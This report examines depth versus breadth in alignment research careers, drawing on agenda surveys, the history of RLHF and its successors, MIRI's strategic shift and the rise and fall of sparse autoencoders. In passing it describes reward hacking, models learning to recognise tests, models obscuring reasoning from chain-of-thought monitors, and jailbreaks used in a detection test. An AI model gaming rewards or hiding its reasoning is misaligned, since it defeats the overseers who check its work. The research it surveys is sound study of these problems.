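# Breadth and deep specialization in alignment research careers

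## What do depth, breadth and a T-shaped profile mean in alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It grew out of arguments by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines far more capable than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical field to a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which named five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not want), scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those of training. Some researchers try to give a model the intended objective in training. Interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings, and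 AI control researchers design constraints on harmful behaviour. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) separates forward alignment (training and design) from backward alignment (the monitoring, adversarial testing and governance that limit harm from imperfectly aligned systems).

Within these kinds of work, researchers follow agendas and use methods. An agenda is a research programme with its own account of the problem and of what would solve it. A method is a technique that a researcher can learn, use and replace, and one agenda may draw on several. Methods in this field change quickly, so anyone entering it must decide how much time to put into one method and how much to spread over others. The usual terms for that choice (depth and breadth, specialist and generalist, the "T-shaped" person) come from management writing and from studies of scientists and inventors, and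 they need some adjustment to fit alignment research.

### Three methods

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. People pick the better output from each pair, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The developers then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool used in interpretability research. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers train an SAE, a small network, to re-express each list using a few active units out of a very large number, hoping that each unit stands for a concept a person could name.

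A linear probe is simpler than an SAE and tests for one property that the researcher chooses beforehand, such as whether a statement is true. The researcher labels examples with and without the property, collects the model's activations on them, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. An SAE doesn't require choosing a property or labeling examples.

### Four layers of skill

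A researcher's knowledge falls into four layers, and "depth" can refer to any of them. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical researcher who uses SAEs to look for deception in language models.

| Layer | What it contains | In the imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What can go wrong with an AI system, and what would be evidence of it | How deceiving an overseer differs from making an honest mistake |
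| Method | A technique, its assumptions and the ways it fails | Judging whether a unit really tracks the concept in its label |
| Tools | Software, hardware, particular models and datasets | The code library for training SAEs; the quirks of one model |
| General research skill | Designing experiments, statistics, writing, choosing questions | Picking a fair baseline; noticing that a result rests on a dozen examples |

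A person can be deep in one layer and broad in another. Someone who has studied deception for five years, first with probes, then behavioural tests, then changes to training, is deep in the problem and broad in method. An SAE expert who has applied the technique to language models, image models and protein models is deep in the method and broad in its applications. Both are specialists in a sense, but the SAE expert would lose far more of their expertise if SAEs went out of use.

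The tools layer is probably the easiest to replace. *Expert Generalists*, an essay on software teams, describes an experienced Python programmer who joins a team that writes in Java. The newcomer asks many questions about the language and its libraries, gets quick answers, and is soon productive because the core patterns of software development are the same in both. This expectation comes from practice, with no measurements to support it. The example also involves two tools for the same job, while RLHF and SAEs are methods for different jobs. A researcher moving from one to the other would have to learn much more than new syntax, though their statistics and experimental habits would still be useful.

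### Specialists and generalists

A specialist's experience lies mostly in one narrow area, while a generalist's research experience is spread over several areas, with less depth in each. These definitions follow *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili. Under the paper's definition, a generalist also has a large amount of experience, a condition that everyday usage often omits, so a beginner who has read a little about everything is not a generalist. The two types differ because someone who divides the same number of years among more areas has fewer years for each. The paper describes the types as ends of a continuum, with most people somewhere along it.

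Depth affects how a researcher classifies problems, as well as how many facts they know. Teodoridis and colleagues cite 1982 experiments by Michelene Chi and others, in which expert physicists sorted problems by the physical principle at work, while non-experts sorted them by features named in the problem statement. Recognizing the principle reminds experts of the procedures that go with it, so they have already begun to solve the problem when they classify it. Similarly, an alignment researcher with depth would recognize reward hacking in two odd results from different models.

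Depth also has a known drawback, classically demonstrated by Abraham Luchins' water-jug experiment of 1942. Participants solved five problems using the same procedure, then met problems where that procedure still worked but a much simpler one was available. None of the participants who had gone through the full set found the simpler solution, whereas over 60 per cent of a comparison group did after a warning to be careful. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, or problem-solving fixation. A short puzzle task is very different from a research career, and the warning's effect suggests that the habit is not hard to break, at least when it is fresh. Still, the experiment shows that the danger lies in fluency with a method, which led participants to stop looking at the problem.

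Breadth also has drawbacks. A generalist has more ideas to combine, but research communities produce, check and describe knowledge differently. Teodoridis and colleagues point out that someone who works across them must learn each community's practices and build contacts in each, often for combinations that lead nowhere. An interpretability researcher who takes up RLHF, for example, has to learn both the technique and what counts as a convincing result in that field.

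In AI safety job adverts, "generalist" means programme managers, recruiters, operations staff, chiefs of staff and others who run projects and organizations. Employers say such people are hard to find, but the adverts have no bearing on whether a researcher should learn one method or several. In this report, these people are "non-research generalists", and "generalist" alone always means a researcher.

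### The T-shaped profile

A T-shaped profile is a compromise between the two types. The vertical stroke of the T represents depth in one area, and the horizontal stroke represents breadth across others. Most accounts, including CERI's *Primer on the T professional*, a guide from Michigan State University, credit the term to David Guest, who wrote "The hunt is on for the Renaissance Man of computing" for the *Independent*, a British newspaper, on 17 September 1991. According to *The T-shaped Engineer*, from INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, Guest had in mind a hybrid manager with both business expertise and computing skill.

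The image is older than that. D. L. Johnston published "Scientists Become Managers: The 'T'-Shaped Man" in an engineering management journal in 1978, and Penn Career Services' *your successful career brought to you by the letter t* (2026) traces the metaphor to the consulting firm McKinsey in the 1980s. So the phrase probably first reached general readers through Guest's article.

Tim Brown, as chief executive of the design firm IDEO, did the most to spread the idea of a T-shaped person. In an interview with Chief Executive, *IDEO CEO Tim Brown*, he describes the vertical stroke as depth of skill in any of a number of fields, such as architecture, social science or mechanical engineering. The horizontal stroke is a disposition to collaborate, made up of empathy, which lets a person see the problem from another discipline's perspective, and enthusiasm for other disciplines, which may extend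 to practising them. Brown calls people who have only the depth "I-shaped". He says that on a team of them, each argues for their own discipline's point of view and the group settles on a bland compromise. People who have only the horizontal stroke also struggle at IDEO, according to Brown, because the firm has to design things, and their colleagues do not respect them.

The crossbar of Brown's T is thus mainly an attitude, though other writers define it as broad knowledge. *Expert Generalists*, for example, describes T-shaped people as having deep knowledge of one topic and broad but shallow knowledge of many. *Training T-shaped translational scientists* (Wasko, Nearing and colleagues, 2024) is closer to Brown. It discusses biomedical researchers who carry discoveries from the laboratory into clinical practice. It separates "D-skills", which are expertise in a discipline or disease, from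 "T-skills", which are systems thinking, process innovation, crossing boundaries, teamwork and communication rather than technical knowledge of a second field.

People may be able to develop a crossbar of that sort quickly. Wasko and colleagues surveyed 281 people who had finished a five-week course in which teams interviewed at least 30 potential users of their research. On a five-point scale, their average self-rating rose from 2.7 to 4.1 for systems thinking and from 2.9 to 4.3 for communication. But participants gave both the "before" and "after" ratings at the end of the course, and nobody tested their skills, so the figures are evidence only that people felt they had changed. A working knowledge of RLHF is a different kind of skill, and the survey provides no evidence that people could gain it from five weeks of interviews.

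The knowledge reading is more useful for alignment research, so "T-shaped profile" here means deep skill in one area and working knowledge of several others. Working knowledge of a method could mean being able to run a standard version of it, critically read a paper that uses it, and tell when it is the wrong choice. An SAE specialist would have a T shape in the method layer if they could also fit a linear probe and ran one first to see whether the simpler method already answers the question.

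*Building bridges across disciplines*, a paper on interdisciplinary coastal research, describes people with real depth in two or more disciplines as Π-shaped or comb-shaped. It notes that some writers call such people generalists, which is nearly the opposite of the definition above. *Creative Polymathy and the COVID-19 Crisis* treats depth, breadth and integration as separate criteria for polymathy, so knowing two fields is a different achievement from bringing them together. The T shape leaves out integration. A researcher might, for example, know interpretability and RLHF equally well but never use one to inform the other.

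*T-Shaped Professionals* (Freund, Spohrer and colleagues, 2024) argues that everyone is T-shaped to some extent, because every working life adds some depth and some breadth. If so, the label alone doesn't distinguish people, and a measurement is needed. The paper proposes a web tool that scores depth and breadth from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. Publications and licences add points for depth, while teamwork, empathy and project management add points for breadth. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that people with higher scores do better work.

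### Measuring breadth

A more exact measure exists for breadth alone. Teodoridis and colleagues built it for a study of mathematicians before and after the Soviet collapse. They took each person's publications, worked out what share fell in each of 33 subfields, and calculated:

breadth = 1 − √(p₁² + p₂² + … + p₃₃²)

where p₁ is the share of papers in subfield 1, and so on. If all of a person's papers are in one subfield, that share is 1 and the index is 0. An even split of ten papers between two subfields gives 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.29. The maximum, for equal numbers of papers in all 33 subfields, is 0.83, but the broadest mathematician in the sample reached only 0.531. In the main analysis a specialist was anyone at exactly 0 and a generalist anyone above 0.290, the top tenth of the distribution. Teodoridis and colleagues dropped everyone in between.

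The generalist threshold is strict. Someone with ten papers in two subfields passes only if the papers are split evenly; a six-four split scores 0.28 and fails. The threshold is also based on mathematicians between 1980 and 1989, and the cutoff for the top tenth of alignment researchers might be different.

Suppose an alignment researcher has written ten papers: six on sparse autoencoders, three on linear probes and one on steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. The researcher's index is 1 − √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.32, which counts as a generalist by the mathematicians' cut-off, but only if the three methods are treated as three areas.

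| How one groups the ten invented papers | Shares | Index | Label under the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs, probes and steering as separate areas | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.32 | Generalist |
| SAEs and probes together (reading activations), steering apart (changing them) | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.09 | Neither; dropped |
| Everything as "interpretability" | 1 | 0 | Specialist |

The staff of *Mathematical Reviews*, a database of the American Mathematical Society, group mathematics papers by giving each a single primary code from an internationally recognized scheme. Alignment research has no agreed scheme of this kind, and surveys of the field group work to suit their own purposes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) groups Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes its own outputs against written principles to produce training data, with debate, in which models argue against each other so that a person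 can judge difficult questions more easily. A researcher with five papers on each would score 0 under that grouping and 0.29 if the two counted separately. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) sorts papers by how they define alignment. One of its groups contains 32 papers that treat alignment as a matter of safety constraints, and it includes both defences that operate while a model is in use and methods that act during training.

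Changing the layer can change the score, just as making the groups finer or coarser can. Suppose that all ten of the invented papers ask whether a model is deceiving its users. They score 0.32 when sorted by method and 0 when sorted by problem, and both figures are correct. An alignment researcher therefore needs to know which layer a claim that specialists or generalists do better concerns before acting on it.

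Shares also don't reflect how many papers a person has written. Sixty papers on SAEs, thirty on probes and ten on steering produce the same 0.32, although someone with a hundred papers may well be deep in all three. To address this, Teodoridis and colleagues also compared specialists and generalists with similar publication records. They excluded anyone with fewer than four papers before the Soviet collapse, because a person with one paper automatically counts as a specialist. Many people starting an alignment career have only one paper and would score 0 however widely they had read or experimented.

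## How quickly do alignment methods rise and fade?

The risk of learning one method deeply depends on how long people keep using it. For alignment research, the fullest public record is a series of annual surveys: *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023); *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*; and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of the consultancy Arb Research. Each lists the agendas its compilers found active, with some of the people involved, recent outputs and, in many entries, a guess at the number of full-time staff.

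When the 2023 survey's lead compiler entered the field five years earlier, people warned him that it had no settled paradigm. He wrote that the active agendas had since "changed completely".

### Turnover across the field

The lists change much less than that from one year to the next. The 2023 survey has about fifty agendas, excluding entries for whole laboratories, and about forty reappear in 2024, some renamed or merged. For example, Open Agency Architecture and Provably Safe Systems both aimed at formal proof that an AI's actions stay within specified limits. Together they had perhaps six people in 2023. In 2024 they shared one entry, Guaranteed Safe AI, with an estimated 10 to 50 people.

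If four-fifths of agendas survived each year, about a third would remain after five years (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a researcher could notice modest change each year and still find most of the field unfamiliar by the end. This rate is only an illustration, because one pair of lists cannot establish it. The 2024 compilers also started from the previous year's list, which probably makes survival look more common than it is.

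Most of the agendas that dropped out between 2023 and 2024 were tiny. One person worked on performative prediction, which studied AI systems whose forecasts influence the events they forecast. Two people worked on a mathematical definition of disempowerment, and about four worked on concept extrapolation, which tried to extend a system's learned values safely to new situations. Agendas this small can end because one or two people change jobs, whether or not the idea has failed.

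The table tracks some larger and smaller cases. Staff figures are the compilers' estimates of full-time equivalents, and outputs are the papers and posts the compilers listed.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on judged outputs (RLHF and its relatives) | About 1,000 staff | More than 1,000 staff | More than 500 staff |
| AI control | One organization, about 10 staff | One organization, 9 staff | A field-wide entry, 22 outputs |
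| Overseeing a model's written reasoning | A project at Anthropic | That project had no public outputs | 17 outputs |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | No entry of its own | 10–50 staff | 2–20 staff, 4 outputs |
| Emergent misalignment | None | None | 17 outputs |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 staff | 3 staff | 6 outputs |
| Concept extrapolation | About 4 staff | No entry | No entry |

Research on models' written reasoning changed course between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic wanted models to reason in readable English, and proposed penalizing dangerous-seeming reasoning during training. The 2024 survey listed the project among those without public outputs. In September of that year, though, OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in text before answering, and researchers soon had far more written reasoning to check. By 2025 the work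 had a new name, chain-of-thought monitoring, and one part of the old plan now looked dangerous. Arb Research notes that monitoring fails if optimization pressure leads models to obscure their reasoning, and penalizing bad reasoning applies that pressure. Someone who had spent 2023 studying whether written reasoning reflects what a model is computing would have had a head start, while someone who had only designed the penalties probably would not.

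Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. It was closely tied to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which broke up in 2024. The 2024 survey estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on it, and the 2025 survey's website gives 2 to 20. These ranges overlap, so the number may not have fallen. Jan Leike and Collin Burns were listed first in the 2024 entry, but neither is named in the 2025 entry. When a reader commented on the 2024 survey that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left, a compiler replied that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda. The 2025 survey lists Leike among Anthropic's staff, so his skills were still in demand after OpenAI dropped the team.

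New agendas can also grow too fast for anyone to specialize in them beforehand. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow antisocial task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways. The topic had no entry in 2024 and 17 outputs in 2025. A researcher who already knew how to fine-tune a model and test its behaviour could start working on it immediately.

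### What the surveys can and cannot measure

These lists record public activity under a recognizable label. The number of links is a poor guide to the field's growth. The surveys went from about 200 links to 300 and then 800, but the 2025 compilers estimate that the field grew by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360. They admit that they also looked harder for links.

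A missing survey entry is also weak evidence that work has stopped. Steve Byrnes, who studies how the brain produces social instincts in the hope of giving AI systems something similar, had an entry in the 2023 survey but not in the first version of the 2024 survey. He was still working, and the compilers restored the entry after he commented. They spent one to two hours on each entry, and for 2025 they used language models to help sort more than 3,000 links. A commenter on the 2025 survey reported that three outputs credited to the company AE Studio had correct links but invented titles.

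How the compilers define an agenda causes more trouble than their errors. They treat work as one agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims or a shared circle of leaders and collaborators, so an agenda can disappear from the list while its methods continue under another heading. In 2025 they also changed their top-level categories from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box" work. Because there is no agreed scheme, a compiler's background also affects how work is classified. The postdoctoral researcher who wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) warned that it probably leaned towards the areas they knew best.

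Publications also lag behind decisions about what to work on. Sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, had 44 outputs in the 2025 survey, more than any other agenda except adversarial testing, even though some leading researchers were already turning away from it that year. So the surveys are better at showing which labels came and went than which skills lost value. Following a single method through its successive versions helps show the latter.

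### From human comparisons to checkable answers

RLHF in its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People compared clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The reward model gave each clip a score, r, which predicted their choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

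If two behaviours have equal scores, people are equally likely to prefer either one, and a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one. People kept comparing the agent's new behaviour while it trained. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip.

Nobody seems to have measured the market value of the skills involved, so the effect of each step has to be inferred from the work it removed and created. In 2017, writing reward functions by hand lost some value, while collecting comparisons and fitting reward models became more valuable.

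**InstructGPT (2022).** Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the recipe to a large language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote model answers and ranked outputs. The developers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Writing elaborate prompts to get answers from a raw model became less useful, while it became more useful to know how to recruit and instruct raters and how to tune PPO, which was expensive and easily became unstable.

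**Constitutional AI (2022).** Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize its own outputs and also compare pairs of answers. Its choices replaced people's choices about which answer was less harmful, though people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. A team whose main asset was a large group of trained harm raters lost much of its advantage, while writing clear principles and checking the AI judge for bias became more important. Experience with reinforcement learning kept its value because that stage stayed much the same. The idea also spread. The 2024 survey labelled OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" as "Constitutional AI, redux", and a year later model specifications and constitutions had their own entry with 11 outputs.

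**Direct preference optimization (2023).** Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers could leave out both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible model implies a score for every answer:

r = β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

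Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The full expression has one more term, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other because it is the same for both answers to a question. Developers can therefore put this expression into the 2017 formula and fit the language model directly to the comparisons, as they would fit an ordinary classifier. Skill in tuning PPO became less useful to many teams, especially those with little computing power. Good comparison data mattered as much as before, and perhaps more because there was less else to adjust.

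The 2023 survey described direct preference optimization as the big advance of its year. The next survey's list of outputs included newer variants called IPO and KTO, along with work on REINFORCE, an algorithm published in 1992. Deep knowledge of one formula in this family could become outdated within a year, and researchers could return to an algorithm that is thirty years old.

**Checkable answers (from 2024).** Programs can check some answers without human preference judgments, such as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 how much models could gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. That November, the Allen Institute for AI's report on the open model Tülu 3 gave the method of rewarding correct answers checked this way its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek described a large-scale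 version in its January 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek's algorithm, a modification of PPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If correct answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two attempts out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Choosing problems of the right difficulty therefore became a distinct skill.

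For these tasks, collecting human comparisons became less valuable, while running reinforcement learning at scale and writing checkers that a model cannot cheat became more valuable. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to recognize the tests and return the expected results without solving the problem. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in the first stage of this work because it had found that they were prone to reward hacking in large training runs. The 2025 survey lists catching reward hacking as one purpose of chain-of-thought monitoring and has a separate entry on making reinforcement learning safe when the reward is wrongly specified.

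Expertise in PPO was scarce in 2022, looked dispensable in 2023 after a simpler method arrived, and became useful again by early 2025, when laboratories needed people who could keep large reinforcement learning runs stable. A specialist who left the area in 2023 because of the simpler method would have missed the renewed demand.

### Has RLHF faded?

Estimates of the number of staff working on RLHF fell from more than 1,000 in 2024 to more than 500 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that the method has faded. Both numbers are lower bounds, and the 2025 compilers, who had rebuilt their categories that year, say that theirs counts staff only "in some sense". The same entry lists post-training teams at most laboratories as doing the work and most of the industry as funding it, which does not fit a decline.

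Developers report that they still use preference training alongside newer methods. Tülu 3 was trained first with direct preference optimization and then on checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1's final stage used checkable rewards for reasoning and reward models of human preferences for general requests. In May 2025, Anthropic listed human feedback and Constitutional AI among the techniques behind Claude Opus 4, and in January 2026 it said it used a new constitution for its models at several stages of training. Researchers are also still trying to improve human preference data, the subject of five outputs in the 2025 survey.

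A program that can check a calculation cannot determine whether a reply was tactful or whether a summary left out what the reader needed. For such tasks, developers need people, or a model used in their place, to judge quality.

The claim is right that the original recipe of human comparisons, a separate reward model and PPO is no longer the standard way to train a model after its initial training. Each part has at least one common substitute. But the claim is wrong about training on preferences in general. Laboratories rarely publish how much money or computing power each stage takes, so outsiders can't tell how far the balance between stages has shifted.

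RLHF has also lost ground as a distinct subject of alignment research. The 2024 survey calls the whole family of methods a "non-agenda", and the 2023 compiler remarked that he had not seen any of the groups using RLHF explain how it would make advanced AI safe. RLHF had become part of making a product. A newcomer can still build a career on it, but hundreds of people have similar experience, and many of them would not call their work alignment.

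### The end of agent foundations at MIRI

Agent foundations had a different history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped to work out the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making well enough to define a trustworthy superintelligent agent. One of its best-known results, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. According to the 2023 survey, theory "used to be all we could do", since researchers then had no capable models to experiment on.

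In January 2024, MIRI published a new strategy that put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI kept technical alignment work in its research portfolio, but said it had grown more pessimistic that such work would succeed in time unless policy gave the field longer. By the end of the year, the 2024 survey described MIRI as a policy organization and listed its agent foundations work in the "Graveyard", the section for agendas known to be inactive.

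MIRI's stated reason concerned time. No rival had produced a better theory, and nobody had shown the theorems to be false. This matters for anyone who chooses theory because they expect it to age slowly. Proponents of High-Actuation Spaces, an agenda described in the 2025 survey, reason similarly. They think probes and steering may stop working if future AI runs on a different kind of computing, so they look for a description of goals that would hold on any kind. Such work may well outlast today's models. It could still lose support if its sponsor's forecast changes, because a sponsor that expects superhuman AI soon has less use for results that might take twenty years.

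The 2024 survey notes that some of the team continued to work on alignment elsewhere. Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, appears in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys under natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same basic concepts. Abram Demski, another former MIRI researcher, supplied an epigraph for the 2025 edition. He recalls that research partners kept drifting apart for a decade, and that then, one spring, his talks with Garrabrant and other colleagues began to affect his own research again. That edition lists ten outputs for agent foundations and four for tiling agents, the problem of how a system could modify itself without losing its goals. Yudkowsky co-wrote a paper on tiling agents in 2013.

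Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it would mean for one to be aligned with another. MIRI was among the agenda's funders in 2023 but not a year later, when they included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds and ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's support was indirect, according to a footnote. The agency paid Kosoy to work on Guaranteed Safe AI, a different agenda to which her mathematics also applied.

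These are the people who stayed visible. None of the surveys would include a theorist who left for a software job, so we can't tell from them how many did. Theorists also had few places to work. Dovetail, a group doing related work, had two people and $60,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024.

### Three fates of a method

RLHF became standard practice. People who knew it early could find work at almost any large developer, but their knowledge stopped setting them apart as software libraries incorporated it and hundreds of colleagues learned it. Judgement about failure, such as recognizing that a rising score reflects reward hacking, stayed scarce. People who knew only how to run the usual procedure had jobs but little advantage over their colleagues.

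In other cases a **rival took over** the same task, as when direct preference optimization took over from PPO and AI judges from human harm raters. The experts' tools and technique then lose much of their value, but the experts keep their understanding of the problem, their data and their sense of what a good result looks like. They are often well placed to learn the rival, because they know what it has to achieve, but they may be slow to admit that it is better. PPO's history suggests keeping some of the old skill, at least where the rival won by being simpler and cheaper, because a new task may need capabilities that the simpler method lacks.

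When an institution abandons a line of work, as MIRI did, its experts may have no rival method to move to, because their employer has stopped funding work on the question. Their knowledge may still be sound, but they have to find another funder, as Kosoy did, or apply general skills such as proof and problem formulation to a different question. Savings and contacts outside the institution probably matter more here than knowing a second technique. A generalist whose methods all serve one sponsor's agenda faces the same risk.

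It can be hard to tell at the time which of these is happening. A researcher who gave up on overseeing written reasoning in 2024 because Anthropic's project had gone quiet would have left just before the subject became one of the field's busier ones.

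## What became of expertise in sparse autoencoders?

Researchers first used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on large language models in 2023, and within about a year SAEs were among the most popular topics in interpretability. By March 2025, one of the leading teams had decided to work on them much less. Several of the people involved published their reasons and described what they did next, which provides unusually good evidence about what researchers keep when a method they know well loses standing.

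### How researchers train an SAE

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than there are numbers in one of its activation lists. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across the whole list, and the list is the sum of the patterns for the few concepts present in the text. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the list back into those patterns.

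An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation list, x, and computes a strength for each of the SAE's units, with most strengths at zero. The decoder multiplies each active unit's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts both halves to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. In the second, z is the list of unit strengths, ‖z‖₁ is their sum, and λ is the weight on that sum. If λ is zero, the SAE can use thousands of units at once without penalty, while a very large λ keeps nearly every unit off and makes the reconstruction poor. Some versions drop the penalty and instead keep the K strongest units and set the rest to zero.

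SAEs are large even for small models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on activation lists of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 units active at a time.

Neither term of the formula rewards a unit for matching a concept, so researchers must look for meaningful units afterwards. They collect the texts that activate a unit most strongly, ask a language model what those texts have in common, and check whether the answer predicts the unit's behaviour on new text.

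### Why so many people learned the method

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on small language models. SAE units often had simple meanings, unlike the individual numbers in a model's activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give "Arabic text" and citations in scientific papers as early examples. Other researchers soon trained SAEs on models as large as GPT-4. In 2024, Anthropic increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit in a chatbot and briefly released it. The chatbot constantly mentioned the bridge in its answers.

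Some people hoped to list all of a model's concepts and search the list for dangerous ones. Sam Marks, a researcher who has built other tools on SAEs, calls this plan "enumerative safety" and thinks it explains much of the excitement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, tens of millions of dollars went into the field. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an interpretability researcher who blogs as agarriga gives much of the credit to Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and mentored many newcomers.

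SAEs probably also suited newcomers because new designs were easy to score. Anyone could propose one and compare its reconstruction error with the previous design's at the same level of sparsity. Researchers produced a series of variants this way, such as TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, and learning to train them well took skill.

### The test at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tested whether they had any practical use. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the result in March 2025. They chose the practical task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B, and deliberately made it difficult. They added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's refusals) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained.

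The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 more from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training examples. The researchers expected SAEs to have an advantage on this second set. A linear probe uses every number in the activation list, so it can pick up coincidences in the training data. A probe restricted to a few SAE units, each standing for a concept, should have been less prone to this.

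Instead, the ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. On the unfamiliar set, it scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. A probe using a single SAE unit could not fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 units fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

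Part of the trouble was that the SAE lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, performance on the unfamiliar set fell by 0.048 (a perfect score is 1). After the extra chat training, the drop was still 0.039.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the data. Early on, one of the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a detector could have done well by using punctuation alone. The team removed this and other quirks, which improved the data for the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the comparison slightly against SAEs.

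One reader objected that the test was unfair because a probe learns the human label directly, while an SAE might find the model's own concept of harmful intent, which could differ slightly from the human one. The model's concept might be more interesting to someone trying to understand the model. The team had considered a similar possibility and couldn't rule it out. But a monitoring system needs the human concept, so the result still counts against using SAEs for monitoring.

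This experiment was only one of the reasons Smith and colleagues changed course. Other groups had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and for steering them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes for detection on 113 datasets. They looked for conditions in which ordinary probes struggle, such as scarce data, wrong labels and a shift in the kind of text, and found that adding SAE probes to the standard methods gave no consistent gain.

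A specialist who saw only their intermediate results could easily have come away with a better impression of SAE probes. When they combined SAE units across a whole text, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent against baselines that used only the last word or word fragment. It dropped to 8.7 per cent once they built a baseline that also used the whole text.

The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic SAE research and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". It also said that SAEs were not useless, that some people should continue to improve them, and that it would keep using them as a tool.

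### Good scores, uncertain value

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind team blamed its slow progress on "significant tactical errors" it had made by tracking reconstruction and sparsity. The team had found designs with lower reconstruction error, but did not know what a given level of error meant for anything it wanted to do. It now recommends testing methods on tasks that stand in for a real safety problem, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

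Korznikov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a good score can be misleading. They made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active in each example, so they could check whether an SAE found them. When some directions were much more common than others, as some concepts are in real text, all four SAE designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. In a simpler version where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

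The choice of design mattered a great deal in this test, but the reconstruction score did not show this. However, the data were artificial, and the experiment depends on the assumption that models store concepts as sums of directions. A researcher who doubts that assumption would draw a different conclusion from the same results.

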